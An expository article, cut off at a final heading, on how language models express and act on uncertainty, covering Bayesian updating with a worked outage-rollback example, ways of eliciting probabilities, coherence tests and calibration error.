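# How language models state, revise and act on uncertainty when information is limited

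## What a model must do when it decides on partial information

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes text in reply to a prompt. People use these models to answer questions, diagnose faults and forecast events, and as agents that take actions, such as running commands on a company's servers. Models must do much of this work before they have all the relevant facts. A medical assistant may have a patient's symptoms but no scan, and a coding agent may have an error message but no access to the machine that produced it.

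The standard account of how to decide on partial information comes from Bayesian epistemology, the study of degrees of belief and how they should change with evidence. A degree of belief in a statement is called a credence and is written as a probability between 0 and 1. A reasoner starts with a credence called the prior and revises it in light of evidence to get the posterior. It then asks for more evidence, acts on what it has, or holds back. If it asks for more, the posterior becomes the prior for the next revision. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses this loop as a model of scientific work, in which an agent picks an experiment based on its current credences, observes the outcome, revises and picks again. A bad revision in this loop affects both the agent's credences and its choice of the next experiment.

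### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose an assistant monitors a web service that has just gone down. Engineers released a new version of the software earlier that day, and the assistant must decide whether the release is at fault. If it is, the remedy is a rollback to the previous version. According to the company's records, faulty releases caused 30% of past outages, so the assistant starts with a credence of 0.30. This figure is a base rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* recommends starting medical diagnosis the same way, from how common each disorder is among people like the patient.

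The assistant then finds a particular error in the logs. That error appears in 80% of outages that a release caused and in 20% of the others. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here it is 4. Bayes' rule in odds form then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

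The odds on a statement are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.30 is odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 12 to 7, which is a probability of 12/19, or 0.63. Counting cases gives the same result. Of 100 outages, 30 come from releases and 24 of those show the error, while 70 have other causes and 14 of those show it. So 24 of the 38 outages with the error, or 63%, come from a release. This differs from the probability of the error given a faulty release, which is 0.80 and is easily mistaken for the answer.

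Only the ratio of the two rates matters. If the error had appeared in 8% of release-caused outages and 2% of the rest, the credence would have moved just as far. A ratio above 1 raises the credence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 is irrelevant and should leave it unchanged.

Next the assistant finds that memory use began to climb within minutes of the release. This second sign occurs in 75% of release-caused outages and 25% of others, a ratio of 3, so the odds go from 12:7 to 36:7 and the credence rises to 0.84. The assistant can multiply the ratios like this only if the two signs are independent once the cause is fixed. Among release-caused outages, those with the log error must be as likely to show the memory climb as those without it, and the same must hold among outages with other causes. If the second sign were just the same log error copied to another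 dashboard, it would add no information and its ratio would be 1. A model that multiplied by 4 again would wrongly raise its credence to 0.87.

### From a credence to an action

The right decision depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as on the credence. Suppose a needless rollback carries a loss of 6 units, leaving a faulty release in place carries a loss of 4, and correct decisions carry no loss. If the credence that the release is at fault is p, rolling back has an expected loss of 6 × (1 − p) and leaving the release in place has an expected loss of 4 × p. The two are equal at p = 0.6, so rolling back is the better choice only when p is above 0.6.

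| Evidence so far | Odds | Credence | Expected cost of rolling back | Expected cost of leaving the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3:7 | 0.30 | 4.20 | 1.20 |
| Log error | 12:7 | 0.63 | 2.21 | 2.53 |
| Log error and memory climb | 36:7 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 3.35 |

At a credence of 0.55 the release is more likely than not to be the culprit, and the assistant should still leave it alone.

Suppose the assistant announces 0.95 after the log error. That figure would be justified if the error were about 44 times more probable under a faulty release, rather than 4 times. Its immediate action, a rollback, is still right, but its overconfidence does harm when the next piece of evidence arrives. If the assistant checks memory use and finds no climb, the likelihood ratio is 25/75, or one third. The correct credence falls from 0.63 to 0.36, and the release should stay. The overconfident assistant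 falls only from 0.95 to 0.86 and rolls back anyway, at an extra expected cost of about 2.4. It may not even check memory use, because at 0.95 it puts the expected cost of a rollback at 0.3, so almost any further check seems not worthwhile. Anyone who relies on its stated probability is also misled, because only about 63% of the outages to which it gives 95% will come from a release. This is a failure of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies.

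An assistant that stays at 0.30 after the log error makes the opposite mistake. It leaves the release in place, which at this stage adds only 0.32 to the expected loss compared with a rollback. If the memory climb then appears and the assistant updates on it correctly, its estimate rises to 0.56 rather than 0.84. That is still below the threshold, so the assistant leaves in place a release that is very probably faulty, and the extra expected loss is again about 2.4.

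The same arithmetic applies when the assistant can defer the decision. Suppose handing it to an on-call engineer carries a loss of 2, whatever the cause turns out to be. Rolling back is then best only if the probability that the release is at fault is above 0.67, leaving the release is best below 0.5, and handing over is best in between. The assistant should therefore call the engineer at 0.63, but if it mistakenly put the probability at 0.95, it would roll back instead.

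Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, test models with the same threshold rule, using costs that always sum to 10. They measure the regret of a decision, which is its expected cost minus that of the best available action. They calculate both costs from the correct probability. They then divide regret into the loss from acting as the model's stated probability implies when that probability is wrong, and the loss from choosing an action that does not fit the stated probability. An assistant that says 0.30 and leaves the release has a regret of 0.32, all due to the wrong belief. One that says 0.63 and leaves the release has the same regret, all due to the choice. The assistant that says 0.95 and rolls back has no regret on that decision, so anyone who looks only at its actions will miss the error in its stated probability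 until the evidence favours leaving the release.

In the experiments, each model saw a table of past cases with yes-or-no features and outcomes. It had to estimate a probability for a new case and, in a separate prompt, choose an action. Some models ran in a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. On tables with one feature or none, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort had zero regret at every threshold. GPT-5.5 without reasoning did badly even on these tables, mostly because it chose actions that did not fit its own estimates. When Sun and colleagues gave it the probability and asked for the action, it chose the fitting one 87% to 90% of the time, which is poor for a task that requires only two multiplications and a comparison.

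### Uncertainty that more information would remove

Whether the assistant should ask for more information depends on whether the answer could help, which its credence alone does not show. Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to chance and remains whatever else one learns, from epistemic uncertainty, which is due to not knowing something one could find out. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, where no added context or training will let a model predict heads with a probability better than 50%. If a coin is instead known to be either two-headed or two-tailed, with no evidence favouring either, the credence in heads is also 0.5, but the uncertainty is epistemic because one toss would reveal how the coin will always land.

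The uncertainty about the outage is mostly of the second type. The cause already exists, and an engineer with enough time could find it by comparing the two versions line by line. But if a fault affects one request in a thousand, it is for practical purposes a matter of chance whether it will affect the next customer.

The distinction is useful but not firm. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, collect definitions from the technical literature and find that they contradict one another. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the remaining explanations would call it maximal for the trick coin, since one explanation predicts heads for certain and the other tails. Researchers who define it by the number of explanations remaining would call it close to zero, since only two are left. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to measure separately.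 Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests of many estimation methods in which the "aleatoric" and "epistemic" scores had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, meaning that both scores ranked cases in nearly the same order.

Conversation makes the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty even less clear. When a question is vague, a model can't remove the uncertainty by thinking longer about the words typed so far, but it can by asking what the user meant. Kirchhof and colleagues adopt the view from engineering that these labels describe which uncertainties someone intends to reduce, rather than a fact about the world. That seems right for assistants. In practice, it matters whether the assistant can make a check that could change its decision, and whether that check is worth the time and effort.

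### Three limits on information

A model can lack a fact for different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

The fact may be missing from the prompt. Kirchhof and colleagues give the question of when the first Harry Potter film came out, which has no single answer until the user names a country. They cite a count by other researchers that found ambiguities of this sort in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries. A task is underspecified when its given facts leave more than one answer possible, and the gap can concern the task itself as well as its details. In that case the probability of an answer is an average over the things the user might want:

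P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(answer | task) × P(task | prompt)

Suppose a model has memorized the release date for every country but assigns a probability of only 0.6 to the country the user has in mind. If the dates differ, the model can be at most 0.6 confident of the date the user wants. More training does not fix this, because the user didn't specify the country. A clarifying question resolves it if the user knows the answer.

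The model never learned some other facts, such as those about events after its training data ends or those in private records. The 80% and 20% in the outage example exist only in one company's incident files. The assistant has to search those files or find someone who has, because asking the user to be clearer will not produce the figures.

The last limit is on the number of questions or the time available. The assistant may be able to find a fact by reading logs but not have time to, because customers see errors for every minute it spends reading. Experimenters often set a fixed limit. Filbry and colleagues allow 20 questions in a game of guessing an animal and six experiments in a task of identifying a protein. With human users the limit is less definite, and Kirchhof and colleagues describe three mistakes a model can make. It can ask so much that the user gives up, ask nothing and write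 a long answer that covers every case, or fill the gap with its own guess and answer as though the user had said it. The last mistake is the most dangerous because the user has no sign that the model guessed.

A model that makes poor use of the facts it has can look, from the outside, like one with any of these shortages. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) lists model limitations as a source of uncertainty, alongside ambiguous inputs and incomplete knowledge. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the table always contained what a correct estimate needed, so asking further questions would not have helped the models. Yet with five features, even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high reasoning effort did worse, mainly because they got probabilities wrong.

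### Why expected utility is the standard, and what it assumes

Choosing the action with the lowest expected loss is a case of maximising expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The simplest argument for this rule is that it tends to give the smallest total loss over many decisions. Across 100 outages that show only the log error, rolling back every time loses about 221 units in total, while leaving the release in place every time loses about 253.

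The case for maximising expected utility in a single decision rests on consistency. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few principles chooses as if maximising expected utility. One principle is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers B to A and C to B to prefer C to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the usual defence, the money pump. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to swap C for A, ending up with A again and less money. A similar argument applies to credences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person has credence 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation. They will pay $75 for a bet that pays $100 if the statement is true and $30 for a bet that pays $100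 if it is false, so they lose $5 either way.

Both arguments can be disputed. The theorem also requires that any two outcomes be comparable, which is easy to accept for the costs of an outage but much harder for, say, literacy and length of life. Strict maximisation may also be too demanding as a description of how models choose, so Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test models against a looser standard of near-rational choice that allows some randomness in the action. But expected utility is still the best-established benchmark for what the action should have been.

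The benchmark needs inputs, all of which the outage example assumed. The first is a complete list of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. "The release or something else" is complete only in a formal sense, since "something else" lumps together network faults, expired certificates and causes nobody has thought of, each with its own chance of producing the log error. Bayes' rule redistributes credence among the listed hypotheses but cannot add a new one. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this problem limited awareness. Their example is a conservationist in Australia who is considering releasing a moth to eat an invasive cactus. She weighs up whether the moth will eat the cactus, but doesn't think of the possibility that it might eat native plants. Refining the probabilities she already has would not fix this omission. Leonard Savage, who laid much of the groundwork for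 Bayesian decision theory, accepted this limit. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, he held the theory to be valid only in a "small world", where it is always feasible to look before you leap.

The second input is a set of usable likelihoods, which can sometimes be rough. If the company knew only that the likelihood ratio for the log error was between 3 and 6, its credence after the error would be between 0.56 and 0.72. That range includes the threshold for rolling back, so the company could not yet tell whether to do it. After the memory climb the range would be 0.79 to 0.89, and rolling back would be right anywhere within it. The prior also needs a source. With a prior of 0.10, the log error would raise the credence only to 0.31, while with a prior of 0.50 it would raise it to 0.80. All of these priors are consistent with the rules of probability, and Bayesians disagree about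 whether anything else should narrow the choice.

Filbry and colleagues built two tasks that show how much depends on these inputs. Their protein task has eight invented protein classes and fully specifies the prior and how each experiment behaves, so the model's posterior can be compared with the correct one. Their animal game allows any animal and any yes-or-no question. The model has to keep a list of candidates and revise the list itself after each answer, which strict Bayesian updating does not allow for, and it has to supply its own likelihoods. An experimenter can therefore check whether the model's posterior agrees with those likelihoods, but not whether the likelihoods were accurate.

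## Getting a probability from a model and testing whether it is a belief

The outage example set the assistant's credence at 0.30. With a real model, an experimenter has to measure it, and different methods can give different numbers for the same model and question. An elicited belief is the probability that a stated method yields, whether or not the model acts on it. To test whether elicited beliefs work as credences, researchers check whether a set of them obeys the rules of probability and whether the model's actions fit them.

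### Four ways to get a number

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. Filbry and colleagues told each model that it was an expert predictor of future events and asked for one decimal number between 0 and 1. This method requires only the ability to send text, so it works on any model, with or without reasoning. But the stated number is not guaranteed to reflect whatever drives the model's other answers. Yamin and colleagues note that later stages of training could teach a model to state distorted probabilities. Stated numbers also tend to be coarse. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) collected 960 stated probabilities from the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning switched off and got only eight distinct values, with 0.05 and 0.95 making up 70% of the answers. Models may also refuse to answer, as many did in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent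 Actions in Large Language Models* when Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked how likely a patient was to have diabetes.

Instead of asking a model to state a probability, researchers can read one from its token probabilities. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picking one. Pal and colleagues told models to reply only T or F and read the probabilities of those two tokens. If T has 0.56 and F has 0.24, with the rest spread over other tokens, the elicited belief is 0.56/0.80, or 0.70. This method requires the model's weights or a provider that reveals token probabilities. The numbers are finer than stated ones, but they describe how the model would begin its reply, which may differ from what it would conclude. A large share on other tokens is a warning sign. In tests by Li and colleagues, the answer words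 usually held nearly all the probability, but for questions of the form "is it either X or Y?" they held less than 0.8 in about 30% of cases. In reasoning mode, a model that has just written an argument for T will tend to put almost all the probability on T, so the number mostly reflects agreement with its own text.

Token probabilities also reflect preferences for particular answer labels. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had models choose between actions A and B in simple games. The models often gave the better action a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A, but a much lower and widely varying probability when it was labeled B. Permuting the labels showed that the extra probability went to the letter A rather than to the option listed first. In other settings, an option's position can matter too.

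The usual correction for both biases is to rotate the options so that each appears once in every position and under every letter, then average the results. Suppose a model without label bias would give a probability of 0.6 (odds of 3 to 2) that the release caused an outage, but the letter A multiplies an option's odds by 4. The model then gives 0.86 when the release is option A and 0.27 when it is option B. The plain average is 0.56, while averaging the log odds and converting back gives exactly 0.6. The correction takes one query per option and works only if the bias is about equally strong regardless of the options' content. Li and colleagues instead vary the order from one question to the next, which balances the bias in an average over many questions but leaves it in each answer.

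An experimenter can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model blames the release in 14 of 20 replies, the elicited belief is 0.70. This method needs only text access, and each reply can include reasoning, so the count reflects many lines of argument. But a precise estimate takes many replies. Twenty replies leave a standard error of about 0.10, and halving that error takes about 80 replies. Pal and colleagues skipped sampling on closed models for lack of resources. The count also depends on the temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks each token. For a one-token answer, a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1 becomes 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and 1 at temperature 0. A model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain, because the count measures how stable an answer is rather than how well the evidence supports it.

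The last method uses a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a prompt, instead of its output. An experimenter trains a small statistical model, called a probe, to predict some fact from the activations. This requires access to the model's internals and a set of cases where the experimenter knows the truth. Sobotka and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B to predict facts such as an opponent's strategy or hidden card, and also asked the models for the same facts in words. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five comparisons.

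A probe can mislead because it can detect information that the model doesn't use. It may also do part of the inference itself, since it learns from the correct answers. Yamin and colleagues consider this a reason not to read a probe's output directly as the model's belief. Sobotka and colleagues checked whether the probe was doing the inference by training the same kind of predictor on the raw facts in the prompt. This predictor came close to the probe's performance for the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a tally of past moves. It stayed near chance for the opponent's type, which is harder to infer, so the models had done real inference in that case.

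### Coherence at one moment

A set of credences is coherent if it follows the rules of probability, whether or not the credences are accurate. The bettor with credences of 0.75 and 0.30, who was sure to lose $5, accepted a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that each look fair by the bettor's own credences but together lose money whatever happens. A model that gives 0.6 to "the release caused the outage" and 0.5 to "something else caused it" can be exploited in the same way. It would pay $1.10 for two tickets, one on each cause, that together return exactly $1. With credences of 0.5 and 0.4, it would sell both tickets for $0.90 and then have to pay out $1.

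Bruno de Finetti proved that the connection runs both ways: a set of credences is open to a Dutch book exactly when no probability distribution fits it. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, uses this theorem to measure how incoherent a model is. The measure is the largest profit a trader can guarantee per unit of money staked:

guaranteed profit = max over stakes b of [ min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ × (xᵢ − pᵢ) ], with Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

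Here pᵢ is the model's credence in event i, xᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and bᵢ is positive if the trader buys and negative if the trader sells. For credences of 0.6 and 0.5, the trader sells half a ticket on each and is guaranteed a profit of 0.05. Each credence must also move by 0.05 to reach the nearest coherent pair, 0.55 and 0.45. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof that the two quantities are always equal. The calculation doesn't depend on what happened, so a model that gives 0.99 to a falsehood and 0.01 to its negation passes.

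Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books in forecasts, using questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark about future political, economic and technological events. They built ten scenarios for each of three rules: the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1, the probability must never rise as a threshold gets harder to meet, and two wordings of the same event must get the same probability. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, both with reasoning, and Qwen 2.5 32B, which has none.

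When each question went into a separate chat, the answers broke the rule in over half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date, and an 88% chance that it would not. It gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. It put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths in fighting between India and Pakistan at 3%, but at 10% when the question used the phrase "four figures" for the death toll.

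The headline rate overstates the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted even the smallest deviation as a failure, reasoning that a trader can raise the stakes. They also sampled at temperature 0.7, so a model could fail by answering 0.30 and then 0.35 to the same question. Each threshold scenario has six questions, and one reversal among the 15 pairs is enough to fail. At least one pair of wordings isn't equivalent, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. The Taiwan answers, which sum to 1.23, are still a serious failure, and Andrews's measure would distinguish them from a one-point error.

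Violations were much rarer when the model answered related questions in one chat, with its earlier answers visible. They fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting representation that all chats share. That seems right, but it also makes passing within one chat less impressive, because a model that can see its earlier answer of 0.35 can subtract it from 1 to get the probability of the opposite outcome, even if 0.35 was arbitrary.

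Andrews recommends testing coherence within one role, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that a model's answers in different roles should agree. These models got the same instruction to act as an expert predictor in every chat, so a change of role doesn't explain their incoherence.

Dragonevskiy offers an explanation for why a model gives the same claim different probabilities in different contexts. Suppose two writers each produce half of a training text, and one asserts a claim while the other denies it. If the writer who asserts it wrote 70% of the passages in one style and 30% of those in another, a perfect next-word predictor will give the claim a probability of 0.7 when asked in the first style and 0.3 when asked in the second. These probabilities correctly predict the text, but they are incoherent as credences, because the style of a question is no evidence about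 its answer, and a trader who buys a bet on the claim at 0.3 and sells it at 0.7 makes 0.4 for certain. More data would not help, since training never compares one claim across two contexts. The argument covers only the initial training on text, and commercial models go through much more training after that. In Dragonevskiy's own tests, on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, credences were close to coherent within one question format, but trades across formats or between a claim and its negation made a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked.

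Li and colleagues measured the size of the violations and compared it with random variation. They audited Jev, a "typed-decision" model from the company TypeSafe that answers a declared question with a probability instead of text. Developers use such models to trigger actions at a threshold, so a mismatch between related answers has direct consequences. The 160 test items came from one collection on whether a sentence follows from another and one on medical research questions. Each item had three possible labels, only one of which applied. For each label, Li and colleagues asked whether it applied, whether it did not, and whether one of the other two did. A tenth question asked which of the three applied. They put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning and read its token probabilities. They also had it state probabilities for the statements and their negations.

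| 480 pairs of a statement and its negation | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | Qwen3.8-27B, stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum minus 1 | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs off by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev was the most coherent on average, but its probabilities were still inconsistent with each other. Asking it every question twice showed that random variation alone would produce an average distance of only about 0.013. It also leaned towards "yes" when asked about single labels, so its probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels summed to 1.14 on average. A developer who asks three yes-or-no questions should therefore not treat the answers as a distribution. Offering all three labels in one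 question gives probabilities that do sum to 1, but they differ from the yes-or-no answers for the same labels by 0.09 on average.

Qwen3.8-27B's results depend heavily on the method of elicitation. The model errs towards "no" when an experimenter reads its token probabilities and towards "yes" when it states a number. For the label meaning that one sentence follows from the other, its token probabilities averaged 0.11 for "the label applies" and 0.42 for "the label does not apply", although the two should sum to 1. Li and colleagues did not test paraphrases, so part of each gap may reflect sensitivity to wording rather than to logic. Jev's answers to two phrasings of the same negated claim differed by 0.06 on average, about as much as its negation error.

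Sending all ten questions in one request left Jev's average distance at 0.064, whereas putting related questions in one chat greatly helped the models Filbry and colleagues tested. Those models could see their earlier answers, which may explain the difference. Violation rates also vary by model. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly.

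### Whether the number guides action

A model can state coherent probabilities that have no bearing on what it does. To test for this, Yamin and colleagues record the probability the model states in each case, the action it chooses in a separate chat given the same facts, and the true outcome. They then check whether a near-rational agent, whose choices may be partly random, could have made the same choices if the stated probabilities were its actual beliefs. They can do this without knowing how much the model values each result.

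For this to be possible, the stated probability must be sufficient, meaning that it captures all the information about the outcome that the model uses to make its choice. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.30 chance of heart disease, then diagnoses the disease in 20 of them. If 12 of those 20 have it (60%), compared with 18 of the other 80 (23%), the model's diagnoses contain information that the stated 0.30 leaves out. If the stated probability were sufficient, the two rates would differ only by chance. A probability can be sufficient without being accurate. A model that gives 0.30 when the true rate is 0.50 can still meet the condition, as long as its diagnoses don't separate the sick from the healthy any further.

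The choices must also show a monotone response. As the stated probability of disease rises, they should shift towards actions that are worth more when the disease is present. With three actions (diagnose, rule out, defer) it isn't obvious which way deferral should move, so Yamin and colleagues look for any set of values that makes the shifts consistent. Let dₐ be how much more action a is worth with the disease present than with it absent, and let qₐ(p) be how often the model picks that action at stated probability p. The weighted sum

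Σ qₐ(p) × dₐ

must never fall as p rises. If it falls somewhere for every choice of d that distinguishes between the actions, no near-rational agent with those credences could have made the choices.

Sufficiency alone shows little, because an agent that states random numbers and acts at random satisfies it. Yamin and colleagues prove that when both conditions hold, the model's behaviour on the tested cases is indistinguishable from that of some near-rational agent with the stated credences. A test of this type can't show more than that, and a model that misreported its credences skilfully enough could still pass.

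Yamin and colleagues ran the tests on four tasks, with 200 cases each: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. The models were GPT-5 at high and at minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, but by very different amounts. To measure the failures, they predicted the true outcome from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the model's action together. Adding the action cut the squared error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 at high effort and for DeepSeek R1, 6% for GPT-5 at minimal effort and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't restore sufficiency. Only Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly violated the monotone condition. In nine combinations the choices clearly moved in the direction the condition requires, and in the other six the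 data were consistent with no violation.

The same models were also tested for coherence. A model's probability that a patient has a disease should equal the average of the probabilities it would give after learning the answer to a further question about the patient, weighted by how likely each answer is. The models' probabilities typically missed this average by much more than a simple statistical model's did. Models that did well on the action tests did not reliably do well on this one, so coherence and action guidance are separate properties.

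Pal and colleagues used bets to test whether models' actions fit their beliefs. They took open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and elicited probabilities from seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by asking and by reading token probabilities. Each model then saw the market's probability and placed a bet. A model should bet on an event if it gives the event a higher probability than the market does, and against it if it gives a lower one. No model did this more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side in most cases. Most of the models could bet correctly on artificial cases like a fair coin, and their choice of side was stable when the instructions changed how they should value money. So they were not betting at random, but their elicited probabilities poorly predicted which side they would take.

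Part of this has innocent explanations. A market price is evidence, so a sensible forecaster moves towards it, but moving part of the way makes the bet smaller without changing its side. The betting prompt may also have led the models to change their estimate of the event's probability, which is harder to rule out. The prompt also stressed that the market was fair, which a model could take to mean that no bet was worth making. All seven models are well behind those in use in late 2026.

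The strategic games in Sobotka and colleagues' study avoid some of these problems, because the payoffs are in the prompt and the experimenters know the opponent's true strategy. The study found one gap between observation and belief and another between belief and action. Probes of the models' activations recovered better estimates of hidden facts than the models stated, and the models earned less than their own information allowed. In repeated games with two actions, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B covered only 34% of the distance from random play to the best possible play, and acting on the probe's estimate would have closed 96% of the remaining distance. Acting on the model's own stated estimate would also have earned more than its actual play.

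The model may not believe the probability that a probe reads from its activations. Sobotka and colleagues tested whether that information affects the model's choices by steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the activations and watching the choice. In the two-action games, this moved play towards the intended target in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. For gpt-oss 20B at poker, it did no better than chance. So the information the probe finds affects the choice, but weakly. The models had to answer with only the action's letter, so they could not reason in writing. The weak effect under this restriction fits Sun and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.5 without reasoning often chose actions that did not match its own estimates. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action mostly disappeared with two actions but returned with three.

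These gaps look much larger than the ones in the clinical tests, partly because the standard here is stricter. A model with a fixed bias toward the letter A loses money in a game with known payoffs, but the framework of Yamin and colleagues would count that bias as a legitimate preference for that action, and the model could still pass. Their test can show that a number is informative about a model's choices, but a user who wants good decisions also needs to know what the model is trading off.

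### Goldstein's case against ideal rationality

In 2024 the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that incoherence is inherent in how language models produce text. A model states a probability by picking a likely next token, and the most likely statement about one probability may be inconsistent with the most likely statements about related ones. In Goldstein's example, two events, A and B, can't both happen, and a model divides its token probabilities among three opinions.

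| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Opinion 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Opinion 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most likely answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each opinion is coherent, but a model that always gives the most likely answer combines them incoherently. It gives 30% for A and 40% for B, both from opinion 1, but only 30% for "A or B", because opinions 2 and 3 agree on that figure and together outweigh opinion 1. On tickets that pay $100, it would buy A for $30 and B for $40 and sell "A or B" for $30, losing $40 whatever happens. Sampling answers by weight is worse, because the model then gives different answers to the same question. A person with the same doubts would state the weighted averages, which are coherent. Goldstein builds a similar case for choices, in which a model prefers A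 to B, B to C and C to A.

The argument rests on two assumptions. One is that token probabilities are semantically coherent, so that the probability of "yes" depends on what the question means and fits the answers to related questions. The other is that the model spreads its weight over several opinions, none of which gets more than half. Goldstein accepts that a model might avoid the problem within a single conversation. The beliefs would then belong to the conversation and end with it.

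The ForecastBench results fit that picture, with frequent Dutch books across chats and few within one. But the audit by Li and colleagues suggests a different cause, at least for Qwen3.8-27B. Goldstein assumes that the token probabilities are semantically coherent and attributes the incoherence to the step from those probabilities to an output. Li and colleagues read the token probabilities directly, without sampling, and the sums were still off by 0.293, so that assumption fails for this model.

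This is also a problem for the more favourable view of Thomas Hofweber and colleagues (2024), who define a model's credence by its next-token probabilities and argue that coherence norms apply to some language models but not others. By that definition, Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning rejects both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Goldstein objects that such numbers aren't beliefs, because they don't combine with desires to produce actions. The steering results suggest that something in the activations does influence action, though only weakly.

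The "never" in Goldstein's title depends mostly on the assumption that the weight is spread out. Next-word prediction doesn't prevent a model from working out the weighted average and putting nearly all its probability on the token for 21%. Reasoning mode lets it do this calculation in writing, and Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models could calculate simple posteriors almost exactly. Goldstein replies that training on text favours spreading the weight because this best predicts what people write. That is plausible for the initial training, but later training can reward accurate forecasts instead.

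Even apart from sampling, perfect coherence may be out of reach. Dragonevskiy notes that checking a large set of credences for full coherence is an NP-complete problem, and no efficient general method is known for such problems. If ideal rationality requires full coherence, people fall short too. Random choices do not settle whether a model has credences either, since the near-rational agents of Yamin and colleagues choose with some randomness and still act on a credence.

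The only part of Goldstein's argument that still holds is the point about separate conversations, which the experiments support. It matters most for systems that spread one investigation over many chats. Filbry and colleagues recommend that such systems explicitly record their credences, so that each new chat starts with those from the end of the last one.

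## Scoring stated confidence against outcomes

Coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong. To check whether they are reliable, researchers have to compare them with what turned out to be true. The comparison needs many answers, because a claim given a probability of 0.7 should still be false three times in ten.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states its confidence in each answer. It states 0.9 on 60 of them and gets 45 right. It states 0.6 on the other 40 and gets 24 right.

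### Calibration error

A reliability diagram plots the share of answers that were right against the confidence stated for them. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.6 is on the diagonal, because 24 of the 40 answers (60%) were right, but the point for 0.9 is below it, because 45 of 60 (75%) were right. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence and points above it show underconfidence. When a model states many different values, researchers first sort the answers into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and plot one point per bin.

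Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For this model it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

A model can have an ECE of 0 even if its stated confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In the example, 69 of the 100 answers are right, so a second model that gives the same answers and states 0.69 every time has an ECE of 0. Because its confidence is the same for every answer, it doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

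### Proper scoring rules

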